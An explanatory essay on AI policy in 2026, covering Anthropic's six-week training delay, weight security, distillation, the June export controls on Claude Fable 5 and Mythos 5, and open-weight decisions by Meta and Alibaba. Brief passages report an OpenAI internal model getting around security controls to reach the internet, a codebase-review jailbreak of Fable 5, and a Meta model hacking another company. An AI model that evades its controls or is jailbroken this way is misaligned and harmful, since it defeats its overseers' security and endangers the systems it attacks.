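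### The cost of six weeks

Amodei called the delay very substantial. He said American frontier companies were rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic led its nearest American rival by three months, losing a full six weeks would erase nearly half of that lead. It would erase about 23 per cent of a six-month lead over Chinese developers, or 12 per cent of a twelve-month lead.

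These shares are upper limits for a delay that lasts exactly six weeks, because Anthropic expects to recover some of the time. Anthropic also loses less ground to rivals that slow down too, as OpenAI had. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security controls and gained unauthorised internet access.

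The delay may slow AI progress much less than it sets Anthropic back. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a group that studies the pace of AI development. The model's median estimate was that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days, which Lifland thought was slightly too low. Research continues during the delay, so Anthropic can begin its January run with better methods than it would have had in November.

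Lifland expects the waiting period to matter more, if Anthropic keeps it while AI increasingly automates its research.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from very uncertain forecasts. They also measure the effect on the speed of AI development, not on theft. Six weeks of work could make the weights much harder to steal even if it barely changed when dangerous models arrive.

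Anthropic had listed its shares on 19 November, raising $81 billion, and ABC News reports that they rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. The rise makes it harder to argue that investors saw the delay as a serious blow to Anthropic, but it doesn't prove that the delay did the company no harm, because other news also affects a single day's price.

### How far the weights are from SL5

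Sceptics think most AI companies are far below SL5, the level meant to stop the most capable states. Published policies support this view, since neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind states a standard close to SL5 for models already on sale. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard excludes targeted attacks by states, which even SL4 should resist. Google DeepMind recommends SL2 with some additions for a model that crosses its first cyber threshold. These policies describe the security each company aims for, which may differ from what an attacker would find.

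Progress towards the upper levels may take years. Anthropic was studying isolated networks, which have no connection to the outside, as a defence against the best-resourced attackers. In May it reported in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that accompanies the Responsible Scaling Policy, that it doubted such networks would be feasible within the next one or two years. It had also moved the deadline for the first stage of this work from May to September to concentrate on more ordinary improvements.

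By October, Anthropic had built a prototype showing how its main work would run under extreme security. The company had put most of its effort into measuring how much the restrictions would reduce productivity, and had given less attention to physical protection. It planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, which suggests it had become more optimistic about part of the problem.

Anthropic thinks its models could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, months before its 1 July 2027 target for a broad improvement in security. Even by that target date, it aims to complete only "a strong majority" of a list whose details it keeps private. The November delay narrows this gap by holding back the model while the security work continues, but it lasts only six weeks, and SL5 may require years.

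Anthropic's promises about later levels are also vague, so an outside critic would struggle to show that the company had broken them. In 2025, Anthropic said it would define ASL-4 in a future update. In its current policy, it recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for some dangerous models, but also says the right level depends on which attackers are most plausible.

Anthropic replies that it can't specify in advance exactly which tests or protections future models will need, and that it doesn't want to help attackers by publishing its defences. It also says that all full-time employees, the board and a separate oversight trust can see the complete roadmap. The company describes the goals as public targets it will grade itself against, not as hard commitments. Google DeepMind has argued that more security than it recommends would slow innovation.

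The point about secrecy is reasonable, but employees and directors are not independent, so outside evaluators could help more. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and Accenture access similar to its employees'. If one of them tested the company's defences and published an overall rating on RAND's scale, the public could judge its progress without learning where its weaknesses are.

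### Copying a model through its answers

Perfect weight security would not stop distillation, in which an outsider trains a weaker model to imitate a stronger one, because the stronger model's weights never have to leave their servers. The outsider sends the stronger model many prompts, x, and records its answers, y. The outsider then adjusts the weaker model to make those answers more likely by reducing the average of −log q(y|x), where q(y|x) is the probability the weaker model assigns to answer y given prompt x.

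The amount of data can be small. A million answers of 2,000 tokens each contain two billion tokens, or perhaps 8 gigabytes of text, which is less than 1 per cent of the terabyte of weights in the earlier example. At $40 per million output tokens, the answers would cost $80,000. An outsider can spread the requests over many accounts so each account looks like an ordinary customer's. A limit on outgoing data that would slow the theft of the weights for days would not affect these requests, because the provider sends out the answers deliberately.

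Distillation copies a model less completely than theft does. The outsider still needs a reasonably good model to start with and enough computing power to train it, and the result may be worse than the original. The copy also learns only from what the provider lets users see. If filters block requests for exploits, the copy will not learn to build exploits from those answers, whereas a thief with the weights can try to remove the original model's refusals. Claude Fable 5's filters also target distillation.

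Even an imperfect copy of a model can reduce its developer's lead. eWeek's *Anthropic Denies Supporting Open-Weight AI Ban, Urges Safety Tests* reports Amodei's argument that industrial-scale distillation lets competitors catch up while spending less on computing. If rivals can learn quickly from each model Anthropic sells, its lead may be shorter than its own research would suggest, and each week it delays training uses up a larger share of that lead.

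Better defences against distillation may also make theft of model weights more likely. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley suggested that Anthropic and OpenAI had made distillation much harder for Chinese companies, which were falling behind as a result. If so, Anthropic could wait more safely, but those companies or their government would have more reason to steal the weights. This is speculation about motives, but it is a plausible reason for a developer to strengthen weight security soon after tightening hosted access.

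### The delay as evidence of concern

The delay is voluntary and slows Anthropic's own development, which makes it better evidence of concern than a warning or a roadmap. Anthropic also moved people from the teams that make its models more capable. Under the spending model described earlier, a company that gives up development time for security is acting as though it would bear a large loss from a theft.

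But outsiders know about the delay only because Anthropic announced it. Another commenter, Archimedes, asked whether the company had finished pretraining one set of models and would spend the next weeks on later stages of their training. In that case, a gap before the next large run might be part of its normal schedule. Amodei's announcement does not rule this out, since he did not publish the original schedule or say what Anthropic would use its computers for in the meantime.

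The delay may have been a fairly small sacrifice, so it should change an observer's mind less than a long halt would. In the invented example used earlier, a three-month delay raised an observer's confidence that the developer was worried from 50 to 91 per cent. If 30 per cent of worried developers and 15 per cent of unworried ones would accept a six-week delay while research continued, the same calculation gives 67 per cent.

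Outright deception about the delay is unlikely. Anthropic is now a listed company, so misleading investors about its training schedule could bring legal trouble. Many employees would also know if the delay were false, and some joined because of the company's position on safety. The evaluators working inside Anthropic could settle much of the remaining doubt by confirming when the company had planned to start the run and what it did instead.

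Other decisions support Anthropic's account. The April security effort also took staff from product development, well before Amodei publicly called for a slower pace. Johnson quotes Amodei as saying the company had recently held back the general release of new models until it improved its misuse filters, and had limited employees' use of another model while it strengthened monitoring. Mowshowitz (2026) is less flattering in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writing that Anthropic sometimes accepts a short-term disadvantage to do the right thing, but not always.

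### Regulatory capture and the antitrust suit

The delay also has a political purpose, which Amodei states openly. In September, he had already called for companies to slow the improvement of their models in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). In November, he described Anthropic's voluntary measures as first steps towards the law he was proposing. That law would require risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies and the longer waiting period, and it would let the government block dangerous training or releases.

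Amodei hopes that Anthropic's example will put pressure on other companies, a strategy he calls a "Race to the Top". He says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down about the safety practices that attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies often become more interested in the practices. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is also racing to build more powerful AI, which encourages its competitors to do the same.

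Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture". This means that a company or industry shapes rules for its own benefit, often by making compliance too expensive for smaller competitors. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) covers an earlier dispute between Sacks and Amodei in August, when Amodei said that Anthropic tried to design proposals that slowed frontier companies and gave smaller ones an advantage. Many of the rules Anthropic had supported exempted companies with low revenue or training costs, or applied only to the most advanced models.

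Those exemptions partly address the charge because they protect small startups, but they offer little to a company that is just reaching the frontier and must suddenly pay for tests, evaluators and stronger security. Anthropic, which has just raised $81 billion, could afford those costs more easily. A general slowdown could also help Anthropic keep its lead if it is ahead when the rules take effect.

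Other parts of the proposal are hard to explain as regulatory capture. Amodei wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he opposes weakening companies' liability for the harm they cause. A company writing rules for its own convenience would more likely ask for a single national standard and protection from lawsuits. The waiting period and the power to block training would also restrict Anthropic at least as much as its rivals.

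A worried company in a race would also ask for regulation. In Gan's model, discussed earlier, a developer is much more willing to accept a delay under a common rule than alone. A company in that position could sincerely want a rule that bound everyone and also benefit from it, so the request is poor evidence for or against Anthropic's sincerity.

Competition law makes a voluntary agreement riskier than separate decisions. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slower pace. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow talks about safety, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

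The suit gives each company a reason to present any delay as its own decision. Similar behaviour by competitors doesn't by itself prove an agreement under American law, and the companies gave different reasons for their delays. OpenAI's followed an incident, while Anthropic said its own did not. But the legal risk discourages the direct promises between companies that would make a long delay easier for everyone. Without a waiver or a law, Anthropic can extend its delay in January only if it accepts that its competitors may keep going.

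## The US government's June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models

Anthropic chose to restrict Mythos Preview and delay its next training run, but in June 2026 the US government made a release decision for the company. Three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the Commerce Department imposed an export control, a legal rule that forbids sending a technology abroad or requires a licence to do so. This one required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. A year earlier, the same administration had dropped the only previous export control on AI models.

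### From the Diffusion Rule to the AI Action Plan

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, a week before it left office. Most of the rule concerned advanced chips, but it also required a licence to send abroad the weights of some closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It made exceptions for companies from close allies.

Training a typical language model takes roughly six operations per weight for each training token. A model with 500 billion weights trained on 40 trillion tokens would need 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, just enough for the rule to apply. Developers can calculate this before training starts, which makes computing power a convenient trigger. But it measures only what goes into a model, so the rule would not have covered a smaller model that was unusually good at hacking.

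The rule exempted published weights, and also closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model. It therefore combined a fixed limit with a threshold that rose as open-weight models improved, so a Chinese developer could have loosened American controls by publishing the weights of a strong model.

In May 2025, shortly before companies had to comply, Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) quotes the department as saying that the rule "would have stifled American innovation". Two months later, in its AI Action Plan, the administration left the choice between open and closed release to developers and said the government should encourage open-weight models. The administration argued that these models help startups, researchers and businesses with sensitive data, and that the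 United States would gain influence if other countries built on American models.

### What Commerce ordered

Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for particular exports. Commerce had often sent such letters to chip companies about specific customers in China. Lutnick's letter covered every foreign national anywhere, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. According to a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times (2026), Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply.

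Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models worldwide. Its other models stayed available.

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn. He did not cite evidence. Officials told Anthropic they had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5, the version with filters meant to block most hacking requests.

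Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the jailbreak technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. The company said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. It also said that narrow jailbreaks affect every developer's safeguards, and that if the government recalled every model with one, nearly all new releases would halt.

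This account comes from the company under investigation, and the government has not published its evidence. The two sides may also have disagreed more about how much risk to accept than about the jailbreak. Anthropic expected some attacks to get through its filters and relied on monitoring to catch them. An official worried about foreign intelligence services could reasonably want more protection, because a skilled service might find a better jailbreak and keep it secret.

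The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns about the models' safeguards with the White House before the letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), would not confirm or deny this to a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks.

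### How the controls ended

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials in Washington on the Monday after the letter, and daily talks followed. Officials said they would lift the restrictions once Anthropic had dealt with their security concerns, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Fortune (2026).

On 26 June, Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Commerce had assessed "diversion risks", the chance that the model would reach the wrong users. The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place. On 30 June, Lutnick removed the licence requirement for both models, ending what Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) describes as an 18-day standoff.

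*US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models* (Asokan, 2026) reports that Lutnick credited Anthropic with taking steps to address the risks "in close coordination with the US government". The company had also promised to work with officials on protocols, standards and future releases. Lutnick said on X that the talks aimed to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). None of these explanations includes a test that Fable 5 failed on 12 June and passed on 30 June. Anthropic may have fixed a real weakness, but its promise of future cooperation could have mattered just as much.

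### Treating access as an export

An export normally involves sending something abroad, such as a machine or a file. American law also treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as a "deemed export", which is how the letter could cover Anthropic's own staff. But someone who uses a hosted model receives only its answers.

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the order unprecedented. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over remote access. The bill suggests that BIS did not clearly have that authority already.

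Lutnick relied on two legal provisions, and neither fits the order well. One lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. But export law defines "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and Mayer Brown found that the letter did not identify such an item. The other allows a licence requirement when an item might reach military intelligence users in particular countries, such as China and Russia, but Lutnick also used it to restrict Canadians and Britons.

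The best argument for Commerce is that a foreign spy may not need the weights, because a hosted model could write a working exploit and send it to him across the border. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS may have been concerned only with such offensive outputs, not with all AI models. But the order was much broader. It stopped a lawyer in Toronto from using Fable 5 to edit a contract, and a legal technology company with employees in Canada sued to overturn it. Commerce lifted the controls so quickly that a court may never decide whether the department had the power to impose them.

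In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democratic and two Republican House members also questioned the procedure, asking whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the law requires for emerging technologies. Kessler later told Congress that there had been no interagency review and that is-informed letters did not require one.

### Conflicting interests within the government

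The government wanted to keep advanced hacking abilities from its adversaries, but it also wanted to use them. On 5 June, a week before the order, President Trump signed a memorandum telling security agencies to work with industry to make the best frontier models "broadly available to national security professionals". But in February he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and in March the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had insisted on using purchased models "for any lawful purpose", while Anthropic had wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance.

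The June order also weakened cyber defence, because organisations lost the tool they had been using to find flaws in their own systems. Axios reported that allies lost it too. Commerce restored Mythos 5 to selected defenders four days before it let Anthropic sell Fable 5 to the public again, which suggests that it put defence ahead of sales. But Fable 5 may have taken longer to clear because the disputed jailbreak concerned its filters.

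The controls also put American companies' sales at risk. Foreign customers learned that Washington could cut them off without warning, which gives them a reason to prefer an open-weight model they can run themselves. Anthropic had recently filed for a public listing at a valuation of $965 billion, and Kahn thought investors might doubt that the company could stay at the frontier if the government kept singling it out.

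Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, contrasted the order with the administration's willingness to sell advanced chips to China. He had a point, because a country that buys chips can use them for years to train its own models, while a provider can end access to a hosted model within hours. The administration may have treated the two differently partly because chip sales bring in money immediately and their dangers come later, whereas officials could picture a foreign spy using Fable 5 that same week.

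An article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, disputes the strategy behind such controls. It argues that the United States cannot secure most of AI's economic benefits by keeping its best models to itself. Kahn quotes Marcus's warning that Chinese-born researchers at American laboratories might go home.

### Whether officials applied a threshold

The model's capability helps explain why officials were worried. Mythos Preview, which was comparable to the new models or slightly weaker, had been well ahead of the trend in building exploits. But there is little sign that Commerce had a capability threshold in June, which would have to specify a level of ability and apply to every model that reached it.

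Commerce had not required a licence for Mythos Preview, even when Anthropic extended it to partners in more than 15 countries on 2 June. According to Anthropic, the government had also helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, and it did not stop the release. Officials then heard about a jailbreak between 9 and 12 June. The timing therefore better fits a government reacting to an incident than one applying a threshold.

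The jailbreak would still be good evidence of danger if it had unlocked abilities that other models lacked. On Epoch AI's index, Mythos Preview was about four months ahead of GPT-5.5 in building exploits, so a method that removed all of Fable 5's filters would have given attackers a new ability. According to Anthropic, this jailbreak only let Fable 5 find flaws that GPT-5.5 could find too. The House members asked Commerce whether the ability that worried it was unique to one model and whether it had judged every model by the same standard.

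Kessler said the government makes its own assessments of frontier models and pointed to Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests them. The government may therefore have had evidence that Anthropic never saw. Without a published standard, other developers could not tell whether their models might face controls too.

Some observers blamed Anthropic's publicity. The security researcher Peter Girnus, whom Kahn quotes, said the company had described its product "as a munition in every press release" until a government believed it. Anthropic's warnings probably did draw attention to its models, but outside testers had confirmed much of what the company said about Mythos Preview. Officials who acted on the model's reputation were therefore also responding, indirectly, to its capability.

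Others suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic for its dispute with the Pentagon. OpenAI's experience suggests that this was not the full explanation. On 26 June, the day Commerce partly relaxed the order, Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners. OpenAI said it had done so at the government's request and expected to make the model more widely available within weeks. The government was evidently cautious about more than one company's models, although it made a request of OpenAI and threatened Anthropic with prosecution. Seeing what happened to Anthropic must also have made it harder for OpenAI to refuse.

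Officials most likely judged one well-known model too dangerous after hearing that its filters had a gap. The model's capability made that judgement plausible, but it doesn't explain why the order came on 12 June, why it covered all foreigners or why it ended 18 days later.

### The executive order and the proposals in Congress

Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), that would base the government's response on tests. It gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners,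 and can work with officials to choose those partners. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

Developers take part voluntarily, but Breaking Defense (2026) notes that they cannot opt out of the NSA's benchmarking. Ropes & Gray (2026), another law firm, points out that an intelligence agency, not a civilian regulator, makes the final decision. The NSA has the expertise to judge hacking tools. It also conducts its own cyber operations, so it has an interest in early access as well as in safety.

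The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models, but it doesn't prevent Commerce from using other laws, which Commerce did ten days later. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's process. That threat makes it hard for a developer to refuse voluntary testing.

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, but that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the White House had not published the framework by 10 September, although the framework was not classified. Keeping the thresholds secret may stop developers from training models to score just below them,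 but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the NSA applies the same thresholds to every company.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies other possible gaps. Major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or 30 days might be too short to find the risks.

Members of Congress have since made three major proposals, which *Transformer* described in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None is law. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

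| Measure | What triggers government action | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule (2025, dropped) | Computing power used in training | A licence to send closed weights abroad |
| June 2026 letter to Anthropic | The Commerce Secretary's judgement of named models | A licence for any foreign national's access |
| June 2026 executive order | Classified cyber tests and the NSA director's judgement | Voluntary early access for the government |
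| FRONTIER Act | Danger found by the new regulator | Power to block a model, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | The planned release of an advanced model | Approval needed before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Danger found by the new regulator, or capabilities growing too fast | Power to block a model or limit the pace of progress |

Computing power is the easiest trigger to apply consistently but the least related to danger. Tests measure danger more directly, but someone still has to decide which results are unacceptable. Under the MONITOR Act, the developer must seek approval for any advanced model, so the government can act without first finding danger. That would prevent a repeat of June, when officials intervened only after the public had started using Fable 5, but it would also delay models that turn out to be harmless.

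### Why published weights escape export controls

The June order took effect within hours because Anthropic controlled the only servers running the models. Had it published Fable 5's weights on 9 June, the same letter could have stopped Anthropic from distributing more copies but could not have recalled existing ones. In three days, a single connection at one gigabit per second could send about 32 copies of a one-terabyte model.

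Publishing a model also creates a legal obstacle to controlling it, because American export rules generally do not cover public information. A licence requirement depends on the supplier being able to check each customer, which an open download site does not do. Just Security argues that requiring developers to verify who downloads their models would destroy the openness that makes the models useful, while doing little about domestic misuse. The developer of a published model also cannot respond to a jailbreak by improving its filters, as Anthropic could with Fable 5.

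The Diffusion Rule's exemption for published weights reflected these limits, but it also created a strange incentive to publish. A developer that needed a licence to share a model with one foreign company could have avoided that requirement by releasing the weights to everyone, including foreign intelligence services.

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a model's weights are published, if they target the right chokepoints. Advanced chips are one candidate, since the largest models need many of them to serve large numbers of users. Chip controls help much less against a small model, or against an attacker who needs to run only a few copies of a large one.

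American export law also gives the US government little control over models that foreign developers publish. Tech Policy Press reports that some administration officials suggested restricting Chinese open-weight models in retaliation for alleged distillation of American ones. A ban could keep American companies from using these models, but attackers elsewhere could still download them. The Chinese government has more direct power over its own developers, and in October it proposed export controls that would cover some AI models.

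The government would have to act on American open-weight models before their release. Tech Policy Press opposes a ban but argues that developers of both open-weight and closed models should have to reduce the risks to an acceptable level before release. The June 2026 executive order could support a pre-release review, because the NSA can designate a model that is still in development. But the review is voluntary, and the order is based on the assumption that a developer will give a dangerous model to trusted partners first. That helps only if the developer has not already decided to publish the weights.

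## Meta, OpenAI and Alibaba: when business reasons decide openness

Meta and Alibaba, both known for their open-weight models, kept their strongest models closed as the models improved, then published weights again in 2026. Both companies had business reasons for each change. The common explanation that closed models have become too dangerous to publish can't fully explain these decisions, because the models released in 2026 were more capable than some the companies had withheld.

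### Meta's two changes of policy

| Date | What Meta did | Safety reason it gave | Commercial reason, stated or likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–2024 | Published its Llama models | – | It sold advertising, so free models cost it few sales |
| July 2025 | Warned that it might not publish everything | New risks from superintelligence | It trailed its rivals and was spending billions to catch up |
| 8 April 2026 | Launched Muse Spark as a closed model | "High risk" in chemistry and biology without safeguards (reported on 28 April) | It could charge for access |
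| 10 August 2026 | Published the small Muse Glimmer and promised a larger model | Spreading control of AI more widely | Competition with Chinese open-weight models |
| 15 October 2026 | Published Muse Spark Open | Extra safety training and a passed assessment | Wider use, under a licence with limited commercial terms |
| October 2026 | Kept the stronger Muse Wonder closed | Security | It kept its best model to itself |

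Early on, releasing models openly cost Meta little. *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models* quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, as saying in 2024 that releasing Llama did not undercut the company's revenue as it would for developers that sell access to their models. By mid-2025, Meta was worried about falling behind those developers. In June it invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI, hired Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, and moved its own AI work into a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs.

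In late July, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would be "careful about what we choose to open-source", according to Fortune (2025). Meta had no superintelligent model at the time, so the warning did not require it to withhold anything. The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision* describes the same period in commercial terms, saying that Meta began to favour proprietary models it could charge for.

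The new unit's first model, Muse Spark, was closed. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) calls this a pivot from Meta's earlier strategy. But Zuckerberg promised the same day that the Muse family would include open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

Meta did have a safety reason to keep Muse Spark closed. Its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* found that the model probably reached the company's "high risk" category for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards were applied, and posed "moderate or lower" risk with them. Some of those safeguards, such as detecting users who persistently seek dangerous help, work only while Meta runs the model.

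Other results in the report seem to weaken the safety case for withholding Muse Spark, because they suggest that publishing it might have added less risk than its "high risk" rating implies. Muse Spark was well behind its competitors at hacking, solving 65 per cent of the Cybench exercises, compared with 93 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. On the hardest steps in creating a biological threat, it scored 50 per cent, while an unnamed open model scored 56. The open model matched Muse Spark on carrying out an operation but scored lower on chemical threats, with 53 per cent to Muse Spark's 67.

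The next version, Muse Spark 1.1, gave Meta a stronger commercial reason to stay closed. Meta gave outside developers access to the model through an API, according to its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*. Zuckerberg's 2024 argument no longer fully applied, because a company that sells access to a model can lose sales by giving the weights away.

### Why Meta published weights again

Chan and Ortutay (2026) note in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that Zuckerberg made his case for openness days after one of Meta's models had hacked another company. If incidents determined Meta's release policy, the company should have become more cautious instead of reopening in August.

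Zuckerberg argued that people would be worse off if a few companies, governments or AI itself controlled superintelligence. He also wanted American policy to help domestic open-weight developers compete with Chinese ones, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). The same article gives a security argument for open models. Hugging Face said that in July it used a Chinese open-weight model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents, because closed models restricted cybersecurity work.

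These arguments may be sincere, but they also suit a company that is behind its competitors. ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg defended distillation, saying people should be free to learn from anything they can observe. A developer with weaker models gains more from that freedom than one whose models others want to copy.

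Meta was still selective about which models' weights it published. Muse Glimmer can run on a personal computer with one graphics card, and Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* rates the model's chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower. In September, Meta launched Muse Spark 1.3 and would not say whether it would publish the weights. Constantin (2026) adds in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that the European Union's exemption for open-source models does not cover frontier models, so Meta could not expect to exempt a frontier model by publishing it.

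In October, Meta published a much larger model. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives its size as 816 billion weights and says it can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers. Meta gave the model extra safety training and said the model met the thresholds for release in the company's renamed safety framework. But the original Muse Spark had needed safeguards to reduce its risk, and users can train a downloaded model to stop refusing. The announcement doesn't describe Meta trying to undo the extra training and measure what the model could then do.

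Meta kept Muse Wonder, the more advanced model, closed. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports that Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, cited security and performance. A company would withhold its strongest model and publish a weaker one whether it worried about misuse or wanted to sell the strongest one.

### Alibaba's closed and open Max models

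Alibaba's decisions are easier to interpret. From January 2025, it offered its top Qwen models, called Max, only through its API and chat app, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. It let anyone download the weights of smaller models, such as the 27-billion-weight version of Qwen 3.6. crypto.news linked Qwen 3.6-Max-Preview to a wider effort to make money, noting that Alibaba had recently ended free use of its coding tool. Alibaba also kept Qwen3.7-Max closed, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*.

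While Alibaba withheld its best models, Moonshot AI and other Chinese developers took the lead in open weights. In July 2026, days after Moonshot made Kimi K3 available, Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max. It offered the model through its API on 2 August and also published the weights, which it had never done for a Max model.

Yicai Global's *Alibaba Will Make Max AI Model Open Source for First Time* describes Alibaba as putting influence ahead of the possible profits from a closed API, after other Chinese companies had won market share with cheap open models. Qwen3.8-Max cost about $6 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

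If Alibaba had closed its models because they were dangerous, it should have been more reluctant to publish Qwen3.8-Max than to publish its predecessors. Alibaba could argue that the release added little risk because Kimi K3 was already public, but that argument would justify publishing only after a rival had done so, which is also when a closed model becomes harder to sell.

Alibaba kept ways to earn some revenue from Qwen3.8-Max. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* reports that the smaller Qwen3.8 model has a permissive licence, but companies that sell access to models or AI work assistants need a separate agreement to use the Max model if their revenue exceeds $50 million in any 12 months. Forkast's *Open Weights, Closed Revenue Ceiling* (2026) calls the Max licence "a platform play, not a gift". Alibaba also planned to take a share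 of large cloud providers' revenue from hosting the model, according to Open Source For You's *Alibaba To Introduce Revenue Sharing For Qwen 3.8-Max Open Weights*.

### Why a start-up gains less from closing

A cloud company can earn more from a closed model than a start-up can, because it has the computers to serve more customers. Suppose customers would spend $500 million a year on a model, and half of that would be profit. A cloud company that could serve all of them would make $250 million in profit, while a start-up with enough computers to serve only a fifth of them would make $50 million.

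Now suppose each developer publishes its weights, and outside hosts take $400 million of the business and pay the developer 30 per cent of it. Each developer would make $170 million, with $120 million coming from the hosts and $50 million from its own customers. That is $120 million more than the start-up made from its closed model, but $80 million less than the cloud company made from its own. Even if competition among hosts cut prices by a quarter, the start-up would make $115 million, more than twice what it made from the closed model.

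The example assumes that customers would buy the model if it stayed closed. Many may not buy it once an equally good open model is available, so a cloud company such as Alibaba might publish its model after all. It can also sell storage, computing and other services to people who come for the model.

Moonshot gains from publishing its model weights because it does not have a cloud business like Alibaba's, and American export controls limit Chinese developers' supply of advanced chips. Sacra's *Moonshot Open-Sources Kimi K2 Weights* describes Moonshot's July 2025 release of Kimi K2 as a defensive move. Cheap open models from DeepSeek and others had lowered the prices customers expected, and Chinese businesses wanted models they could run themselves.

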